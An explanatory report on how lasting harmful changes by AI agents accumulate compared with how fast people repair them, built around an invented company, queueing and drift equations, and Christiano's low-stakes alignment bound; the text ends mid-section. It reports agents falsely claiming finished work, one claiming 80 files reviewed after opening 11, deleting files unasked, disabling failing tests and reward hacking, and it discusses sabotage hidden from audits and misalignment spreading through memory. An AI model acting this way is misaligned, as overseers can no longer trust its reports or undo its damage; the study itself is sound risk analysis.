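# How fast harmful changes by AI agents build up, and how fast people can correct them

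## Changes that outlast an AI agent's task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending messages. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) likewise distinguishes models that only output predictions from models that take actions with consequences. An agent normally works on one task at a time. Someone gives it an instruction, it goes through a series of steps, and it stops. Each such run is called an episode.

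At the end of an episode, the program usually discards whatever it has gathered. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes this reset as the usual way to build an agent. The reset does not undo the agent's changes to its surroundings, such as edited code or deleted files. Harmful changes can build up in systems that people and other agents keep using, until somebody finds and repairs them. This report covers how fast such changes build up, how fast people can correct them, and whether the correction comes while the damage is still repairable.

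A harmful change here is one that outlasts the agent's task and makes the system worse or less safe, whether or not the agent intended it. The definition leaves out intent because the code does not show it. A bug that an agent introduces by mistake and a back door that it plants deliberately both stay until someone removes them, though the back door may be much harder to find. Most of the available data are about mistakes.

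### What an episode can leave behind

Code is an obvious example of a change that outlasts an agent's task. *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (2025), an engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how Claude tended to try to build a whole application at once. It often ran out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at one time, and left a feature half built and undocumented. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application working again.

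Settings and access rights last in the same way. An agent that switches off a failing test to finish its task also removes that check from every later episode. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. They also describe how a preference for quick checkout, built up over many ordinary purchases, none of which looks like an error, can gradually become permission to skip the confirmation step.

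Many agents depend on documents to continue earlier work. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a simple arrangement called the Ralph loop. A short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from that task and any saved notes, calls the agent and runs tests. It then appends the result to a progress file, updates the task list and starts again. The agent remembers nothing between rounds, so all information, including errors, passes to the next round through these files.

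Some agents also save memories for their own later use. In an example from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude Opus 4.6 played a Pokémon game and kept ten files sorted into directories, including a list of lessons from its failures. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, lists five agents that keep such memory across sessions and five that treat each task as independent. Even without such memory, a coding agent's edits remain in the code after its task ends.

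A stored memory can be wrong or go out of date. *StateWise* (2026) gives a constructed example of a coding agent whose memory lists a branch, one line of versions of a program, as unprotected when it is protected. Relying on that entry, the agent force-pushes to the branch, which can replace the shared history with the agent's own version. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that faulty memories make agents perform worse. Researchers moved the key requirements of four tasks from the instruction into an agent's memory, then tampered with the memory. Irrelevant entries lowered the agent's scores, and plausible but false entries and contradictory ones lowered them more. Four tasks and one model are too few to give a rate, and the researchers offer the result only as a diagnosis.

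Memory can affect an agent's safety as well as its competence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) includes an experiment with 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case consisted of a history of past actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. Agents with memory sometimes behaved unsafely, partly by following shortcuts that had coincided with past success. The same models showed no unsafe behaviour without memory. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment shows that memory can change behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

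An agent's work can also affect later models through their training data, though this is the slowest route. Developers can train new models on text and code that agents produced, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this is increasingly common. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), tendencies a model acquires early in training may be difficult to overwrite later.

Some effects fall outside the operator's own records, or destroy those records. After OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 in July 2026, several developers complained that it deleted files without being told to. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, reports that one investor lost almost all the files on his computer and that another developer lost a production database. OpenAI called the rare deletions an "honest mistake", according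 to a press report listed in the AI Incident Database. Repairing such a change depends on somebody having kept a copy. Research has paid little attention to undoing what agents do. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 with any way of rolling it back. Deployed products may do better or worse than these counts of papers suggest.

### The report on 80 files

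Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune about a user who gave 80 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. According to this account, Claude Code returned a full report with all 80 files marked as done. The user looked more closely and found that the agent had opened only 11.

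The other 69 files were no worse than before. The harm was in the report, which was now the record of their condition. If the user had saved it in a shared folder without checking it, an agent later asked to finish the review would have found nothing left to do. A programmer building on one of the 69 files would have had a reason to trust it, and a manager might have marked the review complete before a release. Each would have acted sensibly on the information available, but the faults in those files would have received less attention than if nobody had run the agent.

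That continuation is hypothetical. The account is second-hand, the user caught the false report, and Nolan does not mention any later work that went wrong because of it. But parts of the scenario have been observed separately. Anthropic's engineers found that a later agent instance would sometimes see progress in a half-finished project and declare the job done. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. The company warned that users might believe critical steps were complete when they were not.

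An AI agent can leave work unfinished even if it has no goal beyond its task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would end tasks too early as it neared its context limit. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Nolan interviewed, attributes such "laziness" to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in the easiest way, even if that breaks the rules.

### Harm without a plan

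Much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns a system that behaves well in tests but pursues a steady hidden goal from one task to the next. Lasting changes make an AI that misbehaves only in some episodes more alarming than it would otherwise be, because the trouble may not stop when the episode does. Suppose that an agent, in a hurry to make a test pass, removes a permission check. Weeks later another agent, perhaps a different model working for a different person, takes the unguarded route because it is the shortest. The edited system carries the result of the first episode into the second, even though the agents share no aim and need not know of each other.

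The cases above are ordinary faults, but Alex Mallen makes a similar argument about deliberate misbehaviour in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An AI might adopt bad goals only in rare situations that testing before release never reaches. Those goals could then spread to other running copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. An AI might also continue a bad tendency simply because it appears in the text it is given, without any strategy. An earlier Redwood Research post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), raised the possibility that updates to long-term memory could turn an AI that schemes only occasionally into one that schemes consistently. Mallen considers spread during use the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently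 works against its operators, though he calls it quite unlikely at present because current systems are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Both posts offer arguments, not measurements of how often such spread occurs.

A system can take in harmful changes every day and be no worse at the end of the year than at the start. Programmers and agents rewrite code all the time, and a rewrite can remove a faulty function even if whoever did it never noticed the fault. People also find and repair problems. Some changes cancel out, as when one episode sets a time limit too high and another brings it back down, and others sit in code that nobody runs. But a false note can multiply if later agents copy it into new notes. Whether harm grows overall depends on quantities that an operator can measure, at least in principle.

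### An invented company

A hypothetical company will serve as a running example for those quantities. Its agents run 10,000 episodes a day, all on the same code and shared notes. People and automatic checks screen some of the changes before they take effect, and staff repair faults found later.

The company is invented, but its scale is plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told an audience in June 2026 that he had been managing perhaps a few hundred agents that morning, and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands. Those figures are for one person, though he was counting agents rather than episodes and talking about his own product. At 10,000 episodes a day, a fault that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 turns up about once a day.

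The following terms describe what happens to harmful changes at such a company. The letters are the symbols that stand for them in equations.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | p | The chance that one episode makes a harmful change, before any review |
| Review coverage | c | The share of episodes whose changes a person or a tool reviews before they take effect |
| Catch probability | d | The chance that a review finds a harmful change that is there |
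| Inflow | λ | The number of harmful changes that get past review and enter the system each day |
| Stock | S | The number of harmful changes present in the system at a given time |
| Removal rate | μ | The share of the stock that disappears each day, through repair or because later work overwrites it |
| Correction delay | none | The time from a harmful change to its repair |
| Correction capacity | C | The largest number of harmful changes that people and their tools can repair in a day |
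| Point of no return | K | The level of stock beyond which nobody can undo the damage at acceptable cost |
| Hazard rate | h | The chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet |

The inflow is the harm rate minus whatever review stops. If reviewers checked every episode and caught every harmful change, the inflow would be zero, however many harmful changes the agents made. The share of episodes reviewed is a poor guide to how much review stops, because a company that glances at every episode may miss more harmful changes than one that examines half of its episodes carefully. Careful review also costs money, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives auditing every line of a massive AI-written code base as an example of checking that can cost more than it is worth.

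The removal rate includes harmful changes that disappear because later work happens to overwrite them. Correction capacity covers only repairs, and is limited by how much staff and tools can do in a day. For the false report on the 80 files, the correction delay would run from when the agent delivered the report until somebody corrected it, including the time before anyone suspected a problem.

The hazard rate is a concept from survival statistics. If the hazard rate of a catastrophe is 1% a day and none has happened by this morning, the chance of one today is about 1%. Using a hazard rate allows for a catastrophe that happens in a single step, while the stock is still far below the point of no return.

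### Three views of the outcome

One view is that if no small number of an AI's decisions can do serious damage, people can keep collecting data, retraining the AI and repairing damage before anything irreversible happens. *Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes the conditions for this, though Christiano warns that a situation could still deteriorate through many tiny changes that people do not understand.

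Another view is that harmful changes build up faster than people can correct them, because people remove the problems they can detect and the rest accumulate. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) explore a version of this hypothesis for AI systems whose values shift as their memory or training changes, but judge it probably false for current agents.

The remaining view is that the outcome depends less on how many harmful changes have built up than on whether an agent does something in any one episode that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee prove, in a mathematical model that assumes review cannot intercept the irreversible action, that only prevention works against such harm.

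## Equations for build-up, correction and the risk of catastrophe

A few short equations connect the quantities in the table above. They describe the invented company and use made-up numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, so the results don't estimate how any real agent or firm performs. The equations apply to both mistakes and deliberate sabotage, but the inputs would differ, since an agent that hides a harmful change presumably makes it harder to catch and slower to disappear.

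### Inflow

With N episodes a day and a harm rate of p, agents make Np harmful changes a day on average. Review stops a share cd of them, the coverage times the catch probability, and the rest enter the system:

λ = Np(1 − cd)

The company runs 10,000 episodes a day with a harm rate of 0.1%, so its agents make 10 harmful changes a day. Reviewers check 80% of episodes and catch half of the harmful changes in those episodes. Review therefore stops 40% of all harmful changes, which leaves an inflow of 6 a day. If reviewers glanced at every episode but caught only 30% of the harmful changes, the inflow would be 7 a day. If they checked half of the episodes and caught 90% of the harmful changes in them, it would be 5.5 a day.

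The formula assumes that a reviewed episode is as likely to be harmful as any other. A company that sends its riskiest episodes to review will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose agents do most of their damage in areas nobody reviews will do worse.

Adding a second reviewer raises d less if both reviewers tend to miss the same harmful changes. If two reviewers each caught half of the harmful changes and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss a quarter, and the inflow would drop from 6 a day to 4. But AI reviewers' misses may overlap. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. Replacing one of them with a different model reduced the overlap significantly. These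 were ordinary failures at a task, not faults that a reviewer missed. But if the two reviewers' misses overlapped as much, together they would still miss about 47% of the harmful changes, and the inflow would fall only to 5.8 a day.

### Stock and its ceiling

The stock rises by the inflow and falls by whatever disappears. If a constant share μ of it disappears each day, then

dS/dt = λ − μS

where dS/dt is the speed at which the stock changes. A new system has few harmful changes to remove, so its stock grows by almost 6 a day at first. As the stock grows, so does the number that disappear each day, until removal matches inflow. That happens at S = λ/μ, the ceiling. A system that starts with no harmful changes approaches the ceiling along the curve

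S(t) = (λ/μ)(1 − e^(−μt))

where e is about 2.718. Setting S(t) equal to the point of no return, K, and solving for t gives the day on which the stock reaches it:

t = −(1/μ) ln(1 − μK/λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If K is at or above the ceiling, the number in brackets is zero or negative and has no logarithm, so the average stock never reaches K.

Suppose that ordinary rewriting of the company's code and notes removes half of any batch of harmful changes in 60 days, a rate of ln 2 ÷ 60, or about 1.16% a day. Staff find and repair another 1% of the stock each day, which brings μ to 2.16% a day. The ceiling is about 278. If the point of no return is 200, the stock crosses it after about 59 days. If it is 400, the average stock never reaches it. Without the staff's repairs, the ceiling would be 519 and the stock would pass 400 after about 127 days.

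A constant removal rate means a harmful change has the same chance of being removed today whether it is a day old or a year old. This is the simplest assumption in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, and it gives a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Toby Ord used it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to model how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

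The equation gives only the average number of harmful changes present. Because harmful changes arrive at random, the actual number will vary around that average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for this called the M/G/∞ queue. Customers arrive independently at random times, each stays for some length of time, and there are always enough servers, so nobody waits. A harmful change is like one of these customers because it arrives, stays for its own lifetime and leaves, regardless of how many others are present.

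*Simple queueing models* (2012), a set of University of Bristol course notes, proves the main result with a picture. The picture plots each arrival as a point, with arrival time on one axis and lifetime on the other. Customers are still present today if their lifetime is longer than the time since they arrived, and the points for these customers lie in a triangle. The number of randomly scattered points in any region follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events. For the triangle, the mean is the arrival rate times the mean lifetime.

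For the company, the mean lifetime 1/μ is about 46.4 days, and 6 × 46.4 is again 278. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the stock typically differs from 278 by about 17, the square root of 278. The chance of more than 400 harmful changes being present on a given day is less than one in ten billion.

That last figure depends on accurate inputs. If the true harm rate were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the ceiling would be 418, and the company would expect to pass 400. Harmful changes may also arrive in groups, for example when an agent misreads an instruction and makes the same error in five files. *Extensions of Palm's Theorem* (Carrillo, 1991) reviews versions of the queueing result that allow for group arrivals, which researchers have used to model repair systems. If harmful changes arrived and were corrected in groups of five, the typical deviation would rise from 17 to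 37, and the chance of exceeding 400 on a given day would be roughly one in a thousand.

The count also follows a Poisson distribution while it is rising. *First Order Differential Equations Induced by the Infinite Servers Queue* (2021) gives the formula for a queue that starts empty. With the company's numbers, the chance that the stock is above 200 is about 2% on day 45, 50% on day 59 and 94% on day 75. A company that wanted to be fairly sure of acting in time would therefore plan to act by day 45.

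### Changes with different lifetimes

The long-run stock depends on the mean lifetime, not on how lifetimes are spread around it, but the spread does affect how fast the stock builds up. If 95% of harmful changes vanish after exactly a week and the other 5% last 795 days, the mean is still about 46 days and the stock still settles at 278, of which about 239 are long-lived. However, the stock takes about 534 days to reach 200, instead of 59.

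A company that measured removal over a short period could badly underestimate the ceiling. Suppose half of its harmful changes are removed at 10% a day, because they sit in code that people use constantly, and the other half at 0.5% a day. If the company tracked a new batch for a few days, it would measure a removal rate of about 5% a day and predict a ceiling of 114. But the two halves have mean lifetimes of 10 and 200 days, so with three changes of each kind added per day, the true ceiling is 3 × 10 + 3 × 200, or 630.

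After two months almost all the short-lived changes would be gone, and the rest would disappear at about 0.5% a day. Harmful changes would seem to become harder to remove as they aged, although no single change did. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examines the same ambiguity in agents' failures. Ord had by then dropped the constant-rate view and concluded that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the success curves behind this conclusion could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate but differ in difficulty. In a simulation of such tasks, the standard fit wrongly indicated a falling hazard rate.

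Under some assumptions, running the same task several times can help separate the explanations. Nobody can repeat the history of a harmful change, but an operator could sort changes by kind, such as code, access rights and stored memories, and measure how fast each kind disappears.

There may be no ceiling at all. *Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction* (2023) describes lifetimes with such a long tail that their mean is infinite. Suppose that the share of harmful changes still present after t days is 60/(60 + t). Half are gone after 60 days, just as with a 60-day half-life, but 14% remain after a year. At an inflow of 6 a day the stock would be

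S(t) = 360 ln(1 + t/60)

which is about 250 on day 60, 705 after a year and 1,485 after ten years. Every harmful change would disappear eventually, yet the stock would never stop growing. With a constant removal rate and the same half-life, it would level off at 519.

### Inflow that grows

The company might run more episodes each month. To find the stock when inflow varies, take each past moment, multiply the inflow at that moment by the share of it still present today, and add up the results. *Overlap Times in the Infinite Server Queue* (2021) writes this sum as an integral. If inflow starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate g, and a constant share μ disappears each day, the integral comes to

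S(t) = λ₀/(g + μ) × (e^(gt) − e^(−μt))

If the inflow doubles every 120 days, g is ln 2 ÷ 120, or about 0.58% a day. The stock then passes 400 after about 112 days, a level it would never have reached at a steady inflow.

The company would have had to act well before then. The inflow reaches 8.6 a day on day 63, and from then on the ceiling for the current inflow is above 400. Freezing the number of episodes after that date would no longer keep the stock below 400 unless staff also removed harmful changes faster. The stock on day 63 is only about 259, lower than the level where it would have settled with no growth.

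Removing harmful changes faster buys time. If the company doubled μ from the start, the stock would pass 400 on about day 205, some 92 days later. Doubling μ again would gain about 109 days more. Each doubling of the removal rate gains at most one doubling time of the inflow, because the term e^(gt) keeps growing whatever the value of μ. To stay below a fixed limit indefinitely, the company would have to raise its removal rate as fast as its inflow grows, or hold inflow down by lowering the harm rate or improving review. (Harmful changes that agents copy could also produce exponential growth, even at a steady inflow.)

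When inflow is growing, the stock also no longer depends only on the mean lifetime. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, a standard reference on queues with varying arrivals, shows that the count is still Poisson at each moment, but its mean depends on how lifetimes vary. For the same mean lifetime, more variable lifetimes lead to a lower stock when inflow is rising, because the oldest changes that could still be present arrived when inflow was lower. A moderate stock today could therefore mislead a growing company, since it may include very durable changes whose full number will show only later.

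### A limit on repairs

The equation dS/dt = λ − μS assumes that removal rises in proportion to the stock. At a stock of 278, staff repair about 3 changes a day. At a stock of 2,780, they would have to repair 28 a day, which they may not have time to do.

Suppose instead that people notice every harmful change immediately and queue it for repair, that they can repair at most C a day, and that nothing else removes harmful changes. With C = 5 and an inflow of 6 a day, the backlog grows by 1 a day without limit, reaching 200 after 200 days and 400 after 400 days.

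At C = 7 the backlog stays small. The usual model is the M/M/1 queue, with random arrivals, random repair times and one repair at a time. In the long run the queue must go from n changes to n + 1 as often as it goes back. If πₙ is the share of time with n changes in the queue, then λπₙ = Cπₙ₊₁, and each length of queue is λ/C times as common as the one before. Writing ρ for λ/C, the average works out as

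mean backlog = ρ/(1 − ρ) = λ/(C − λ)

With an inflow (λ) of 6 changes per day and a capacity (C) of 7, an average of 6 changes are waiting or under repair. The average correction delay is 1/(C − λ), or one day. These results agree with Little's law, a very general rule that the average number in a system equals the arrival rate times the average stay.

When spare capacity is small, a slight change in it has a large effect on the backlog. At a capacity of 6.1 repairs a day, the average backlog would be 60, ten times as long as at 7. At exactly 6, the backlog would have no stable average. According to the University of Bristol notes, random fluctuations would make it grow in proportion to the square root of time.

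Variation in repair times also lengthens the queue. With a capacity of 7 repairs a day, the average backlog would be 3.4 if every repair took the same time, and 6 if repair times were exponentially distributed, as the M/M/1 model assumes. If most repairs were quick but a few took so long that the average squared repair time was ten times the square of the average, the backlog would be about 27, even though average capacity would still be 7 a day.

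Growing inflow also overwhelms a fixed capacity. If inflow doubles every 120 days, it passes the capacity of 7 a day on about day 27. The backlog then grows faster and faster and, ignoring random variation, reaches 400 on about day 151.

A real company probably falls between the two models. Rewriting removes harmful changes in proportion to the stock, but staff can make only a limited number of repairs a day. If rewriting removes 1.16% of the stock a day and staff make up to 3 repairs a day, an inflow of 6 a day gives a ceiling of 260. Doubling the inflow triples the ceiling to 779. In the model where staff always repair 1% of the stock, doubling the inflow only doubles the ceiling, to 557.

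The weakest assumption in the capacity model is that faults are detected immediately. The false report on the 80 files would not have entered any repair queue until somebody doubted it. Hiring more people to fix faults does little to correct the ones that haven't been found.

### Periodic audits

Some companies might search for harmful changes only at set times. Let an audit take place every τ days and find and remove a share q of the stock, with no removal in between. After many audits the stock just before each one settles at a constant peak, P. The audit leaves (1 − q)P, and λτ more harmful changes come in before the next one, so

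P = (1 − q)P + λτ, which gives P = λτ/q

With an audit every 30 days that finds half of the harmful changes, the peak is 6 × 30 ÷ 0.5, or 360 harmful changes. The stock drops to 180 after each audit and climbs back to 360 before the next. If the point of no return is 400, the company stays below it, but if it is 200, the company passes it on about day 48, in its second audit cycle. Auditing every 15 days, or finding every harmful change at each 30-day audit, would halve the peak to 180.

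The stock averages 270 over the cycle, close to the steady stock of 278 in the earlier example. A company that tracked only its average could therefore miss that it is much nearer its limit for part of every month.

The audit formula also treats every harmful change as equally easy to find. Suppose that the audit can never detect 10% of them. Those pile up at 0.6 a day, or 219 a year, while the rest rise and fall as before. The combined stock passes 400 just before the fifth audit. The auditors might see nothing wrong, since the number they find each month would level off. This pattern could come from sabotage by an AI that knew how the audits worked, or from mistakes in a part of the system that the audits do not cover.

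### Risk from a stock that stays the same

The danger described so far comes from reaching the point of no return, but a single harmful change can also cause a catastrophe. For example, a missing permission check may go unnoticed for months until a request happens to delete the customer records and the backups.

Let each harmful change in the system add a chance β of catastrophe per day. The hazard rate is then h = βS. To get through a period without a catastrophe, the company has to get through every day of it, and the chance of doing so is

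chance of no catastrophe = e^(−β × total change-days)

A change-day is one harmful change present for one day. A stock of 278 harmful changes produces about 101,600 change-days in a year. If β is one in a million, the risk of catastrophe over that year is 1 − e^(−0.1016), or about 9.7%. Over ten years at the same stock, the risk is 64%.

The stock has not grown in this example, yet the risk approaches certainty if the company carries on for long enough. Keeping the stock bounded limits the daily hazard but not the total risk. To keep the risk over ten years below 1%, the company would have to hold the stock below 3 or make each harmful change much less dangerous. The total risk stays below certainty only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough. If the yearly total of βS halved every year, starting from 0.1016, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be about 18%.

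By the same calculation, if harmful changes last 46 days on average, each adds about 46 in a million, or 1 in 21,600, to the risk of catastrophe. Halving the number of harmful changes reduces the risk by the same amount as halving their mean lifetime. If the system starts with no harmful changes and inflow doubles every 120 days, the risk in the first year is about 23%, compared with 8.5% if inflow is steady.

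Adding up the dangers in this way assumes that harmful changes act separately. Some accidents may need a combination of changes, such as a leaked password and a missing permission check. If the hazard came mainly from pairs of changes, it would grow roughly with the square of the stock, and halving the stock would cut the hazard by about three quarters.

Nobody knows β in practice, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about it. Suppose the company considers it equally likely that β is zero or two in a million. It would then estimate the risk in the first year at about 9.2%. If no catastrophe happens that year, its probability that β is the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 45%, which makes the estimated risk for the following year 8.3%. The estimate falls although the system is no safer than before, for the same reason that a mixed batch of harmful changes seems to become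 more durable with age.

### Drift

Some deterioration is easier to measure on a scale than to count. Over thousands of episodes, a company's access rules may become gradually looser. Some edits tighten them and others loosen them, with a slight tendency towards loosening, while reviews and policies push them back towards the original standard. Let X be the distance from that standard. In a common model of such movement,

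dX = (v − κX)dt + σdW

The push v moves the system a fixed distance each day. The term σdW adds random nudges in either direction, and σ sets their size. The pull κX brings the system back, and it gets stronger the further the system has gone. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles* (Grebenkov, 2014) reviews how long such a process takes to reach a limit.

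In the long run, X varies around v/κ, the point where push and pull balance, with a standard deviation of σ/√(2κ). If v is 1 unit a day on an arbitrary scale, σ is 2 and κ is 0.02, then X varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average time X takes to reach each of three limits, starting from zero.

| Limit | Without the pull | With the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 days | about 68 days |
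| 80 | 80 days | about 12 years |
| 100 | 100 days | about 19,000 years |

Without a pull, the average time to reach the limit is the distance to it divided by the speed. With a pull, the time depends mainly on whether the resting point lies inside the limit. A limit of 40 is below the resting point of 50, so the push carries the system past it and the pull only slows it down. When the limit is well above the resting point, only a long run of unlucky nudges can carry the system to it. The average time then grows roughly as e^(z²/2), where z is the number of spreads between the resting point and the limit. This is why the average time rises from 12 years to 19,000 when the limit moves from three spreads away to five.

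The 19,000-year figure offers little reassurance because it depends heavily on κ, the strength of the pull. If κ were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the resting point would move to 100, and the average time to reach a limit of 100 would be about 260 days. An operator who could not distinguish between these two values of κ would not know which time to expect.

Random changes can take a system over a limit even when nothing pushes it in a particular direction. With v and κ both zero and σ still 2, the system would take 1,600 days on average to stray 80 units from its starting point in either direction. Agents with no shared aim could therefore weaken a safeguard if nobody ever restored it.

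The stock of harmful changes behaves much like this near its ceiling. The inflow is the push, the removal rate is the pull, and the random arrivals and removals are the noise. Substituting λ for v, μ for κ and √(2λ) for σ gives a resting point of λ/μ and a spread of √(λ/μ), the same 278 and 17 that the queueing model produced.

Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the drift equation to AI agents. Their measure of drift runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often an agent breaks its rules with how far its mix of actions has moved from a reference session. Their proposed design criterion is that the recovery rate should exceed the natural drift rate, which keeps average drift below 1. This is a weak requirement, because 1 is the worst possible score. Keeping average drift below 0.1 would require a recovery rate more than ten times the drift rate. Their framework also assumes that drift follows this equation,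 and their main experiment doesn't test that assumption because it measures how often agents fail together.

The most important assumption is that the pull keeps growing with distance. Reviewers compare new edits with the rules they see today, and if those rules have already loosened, they may accept as normal what they would once have rejected. The pull would then weaken as the distance grew, and past some tipping point the system might not come back. The models of stock and backlog have a similar weakness because they assume that every repair only removes faults, when some repairs also add new ones.

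## The view that correction keeps up

The equations above keep the harm rate fixed, but operators can retrain an agent on its past mistakes so that it makes fewer harmful changes. The optimistic view relies on this retraining as well as on repair.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, states this view most clearly in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. People can then correct the AI before anything irreversible happens.

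Christiano assumes that stakes are low but does not claim that they are in the real world. The assumption lets him concentrate on finding a training objective that rewards what people actually want, which is one part of the alignment problem. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he said that real systems would almost certainly be able to fail too fast for a guarantee about average behaviour to limit the harm. He also said he liked the assumption because it concerns the AI's surroundings and not the AI itself. Operators can change those surroundings to make the assumption more nearly true.

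### The bound on total loss

The formal version considers an AI that makes T decisions in a row. The symbol ρ, which stood for a ratio in the queueing model, here means the largest difference that any one decision can make to the expected value of the future, if the AI is aligned (does what people want) from then on. The retraining delay, k, is a number of decisions. People can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an AI that was aligned throughout, to be at most of the order of

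ρk√T

ignoring constant factors. The average loss per decision is then ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. A hundred times as many decisions would allow ten times the total loss, but only a tenth of the average loss.

Christiano attributes each loss to the decision that caused it. He starts with the value people could expect if every decision were aligned. He then replaces the first decision with the one the AI actually made, keeps all the later ones aligned, and notes how far the expected value drops. He replaces the next decision too, and so on to the end. The drops add up to the total loss, so judging a whole history reduces to comparing the AI's decision with an aligned one at each step. Training can do this if its objective measures the drops correctly.

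### Why the average loss can fall

The √T comes from online learning, the theory of algorithms that learn while making a series of decisions. The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the learner's average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains.

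In a simple case, a learner repeatedly chooses among n settings, sees how well each would have done, and shifts towards the better ones. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound given by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, limits its expected regret to

(ln n)/η + ηT/8

where η is how strongly the learner reacts to each result. If η is small, the learner stays with bad settings for too long, and the first term is large. If η is large, it overreacts to accidents, and the second term is large. The best compromise gives √(T ln n ÷ 2). With 16 settings, that is about 118 over 10,000 decisions and 1,177 over a million, so the average falls from 0.012 to 0.0012.

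More generally, √T is the best rate any learner can guarantee for convex losses, according to *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A loss is convex if its graph is bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below it. The slope at the current setting then limits how much better any other setting could be, and the proof adds up these limits. A neural network's loss can have several valleys, and the slope is zero at the bottom of a shallow one even if a much better setting exists elsewhere, so the proof does not apply.

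Christiano acknowledges this gap but expects something similar to hold in practice. He argues that training that fails to find the best settings would limit aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A company deciding whether to use agents at all would want to compare them with the staff or software it would otherwise use, and his argument does not cover that comparison.

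### How lasting damage enters

The bound includes lasting damage through ρ, which measures the loss that remains after an aligned successor has repaired what it can. If an agent deletes a database, that loss is the whole database when no copy exists, but only an interruption and a few hours' work when there is a recent one.

The limit also has to hold after earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes a database's backup. By Christiano's definition this does little harm, because an aligned successor would immediately make a new backup. But the actual successor may be the same agent, not yet retrained, and if it then deletes the database, that decision causes a total loss. To keep ρ small, an operator has to put the backups where the agents cannot reach them.

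### Delay and volume

Christiano does not discuss what happens when a company runs more agents, so the following calculation is not his. If the number of decisions per day rises tenfold and retraining still takes a week, k rises tenfold, because it counts decisions. T also rises tenfold over the same period, so √T rises by a factor of √10. The bound on the average loss, ρk/√T, therefore rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the bound on the total loss rises by a factor of about 32.

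Suppose that each episode at the invented company counts as one decision and that retraining takes a week, so k is 70,000. After a year, T is 3.65 million, and with a constant factor of 1, the bound on the average loss is 37ρ. This bound is uninformative because the loss from any decision is at most ρ. The bound would fall below ρ only once T exceeded k², which would take more than 1,300 years.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that runs k + 1 copies of a learner in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before it has to decide again. For convex losses, this brings the bound down to about ρ√(kT). Qiu and colleagues report an equivalent rate for delays that vary. These results hold even if an adversary chooses the losses. If situations come at random from a stable mix, Joulani and colleagues show that delay adds to the regret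 rather than multiplying it, which gives roughly ρ(√T + k).

| Setting | Bound on total loss | Bound on average loss after a year | Effect of ten times the volume on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's target | ρk√T | 37ρ | 3.2 times as high |
| Convex losses, worst case | ρ√(kT) | 0.14ρ | none |
| Stable random mix | ρ(√T + k) | 0.02ρ | almost none |

These figures are mathematical limits with constant factors left out, not measurements of mistakes or sabotage. They suggest that rapid growth doesn't have to make the average decision worse. But in the two better cases, ten times the volume still raises the limit on total loss about tenfold, and the point of no return depends on the total. Faster retraining helps with both the average and the total. If the company retrained daily instead of weekly, the bound would fall by a factor of 2.6 in the worst case and about 6 with a stable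 mix.

### Retraining and repair together

Retraining reduces the inflow of harmful changes, and repair reduces the stock. The two work much better together than separately. Suppose that retraining makes the company's inflow fall as

λ(t) = 6/√(1 + t/30)

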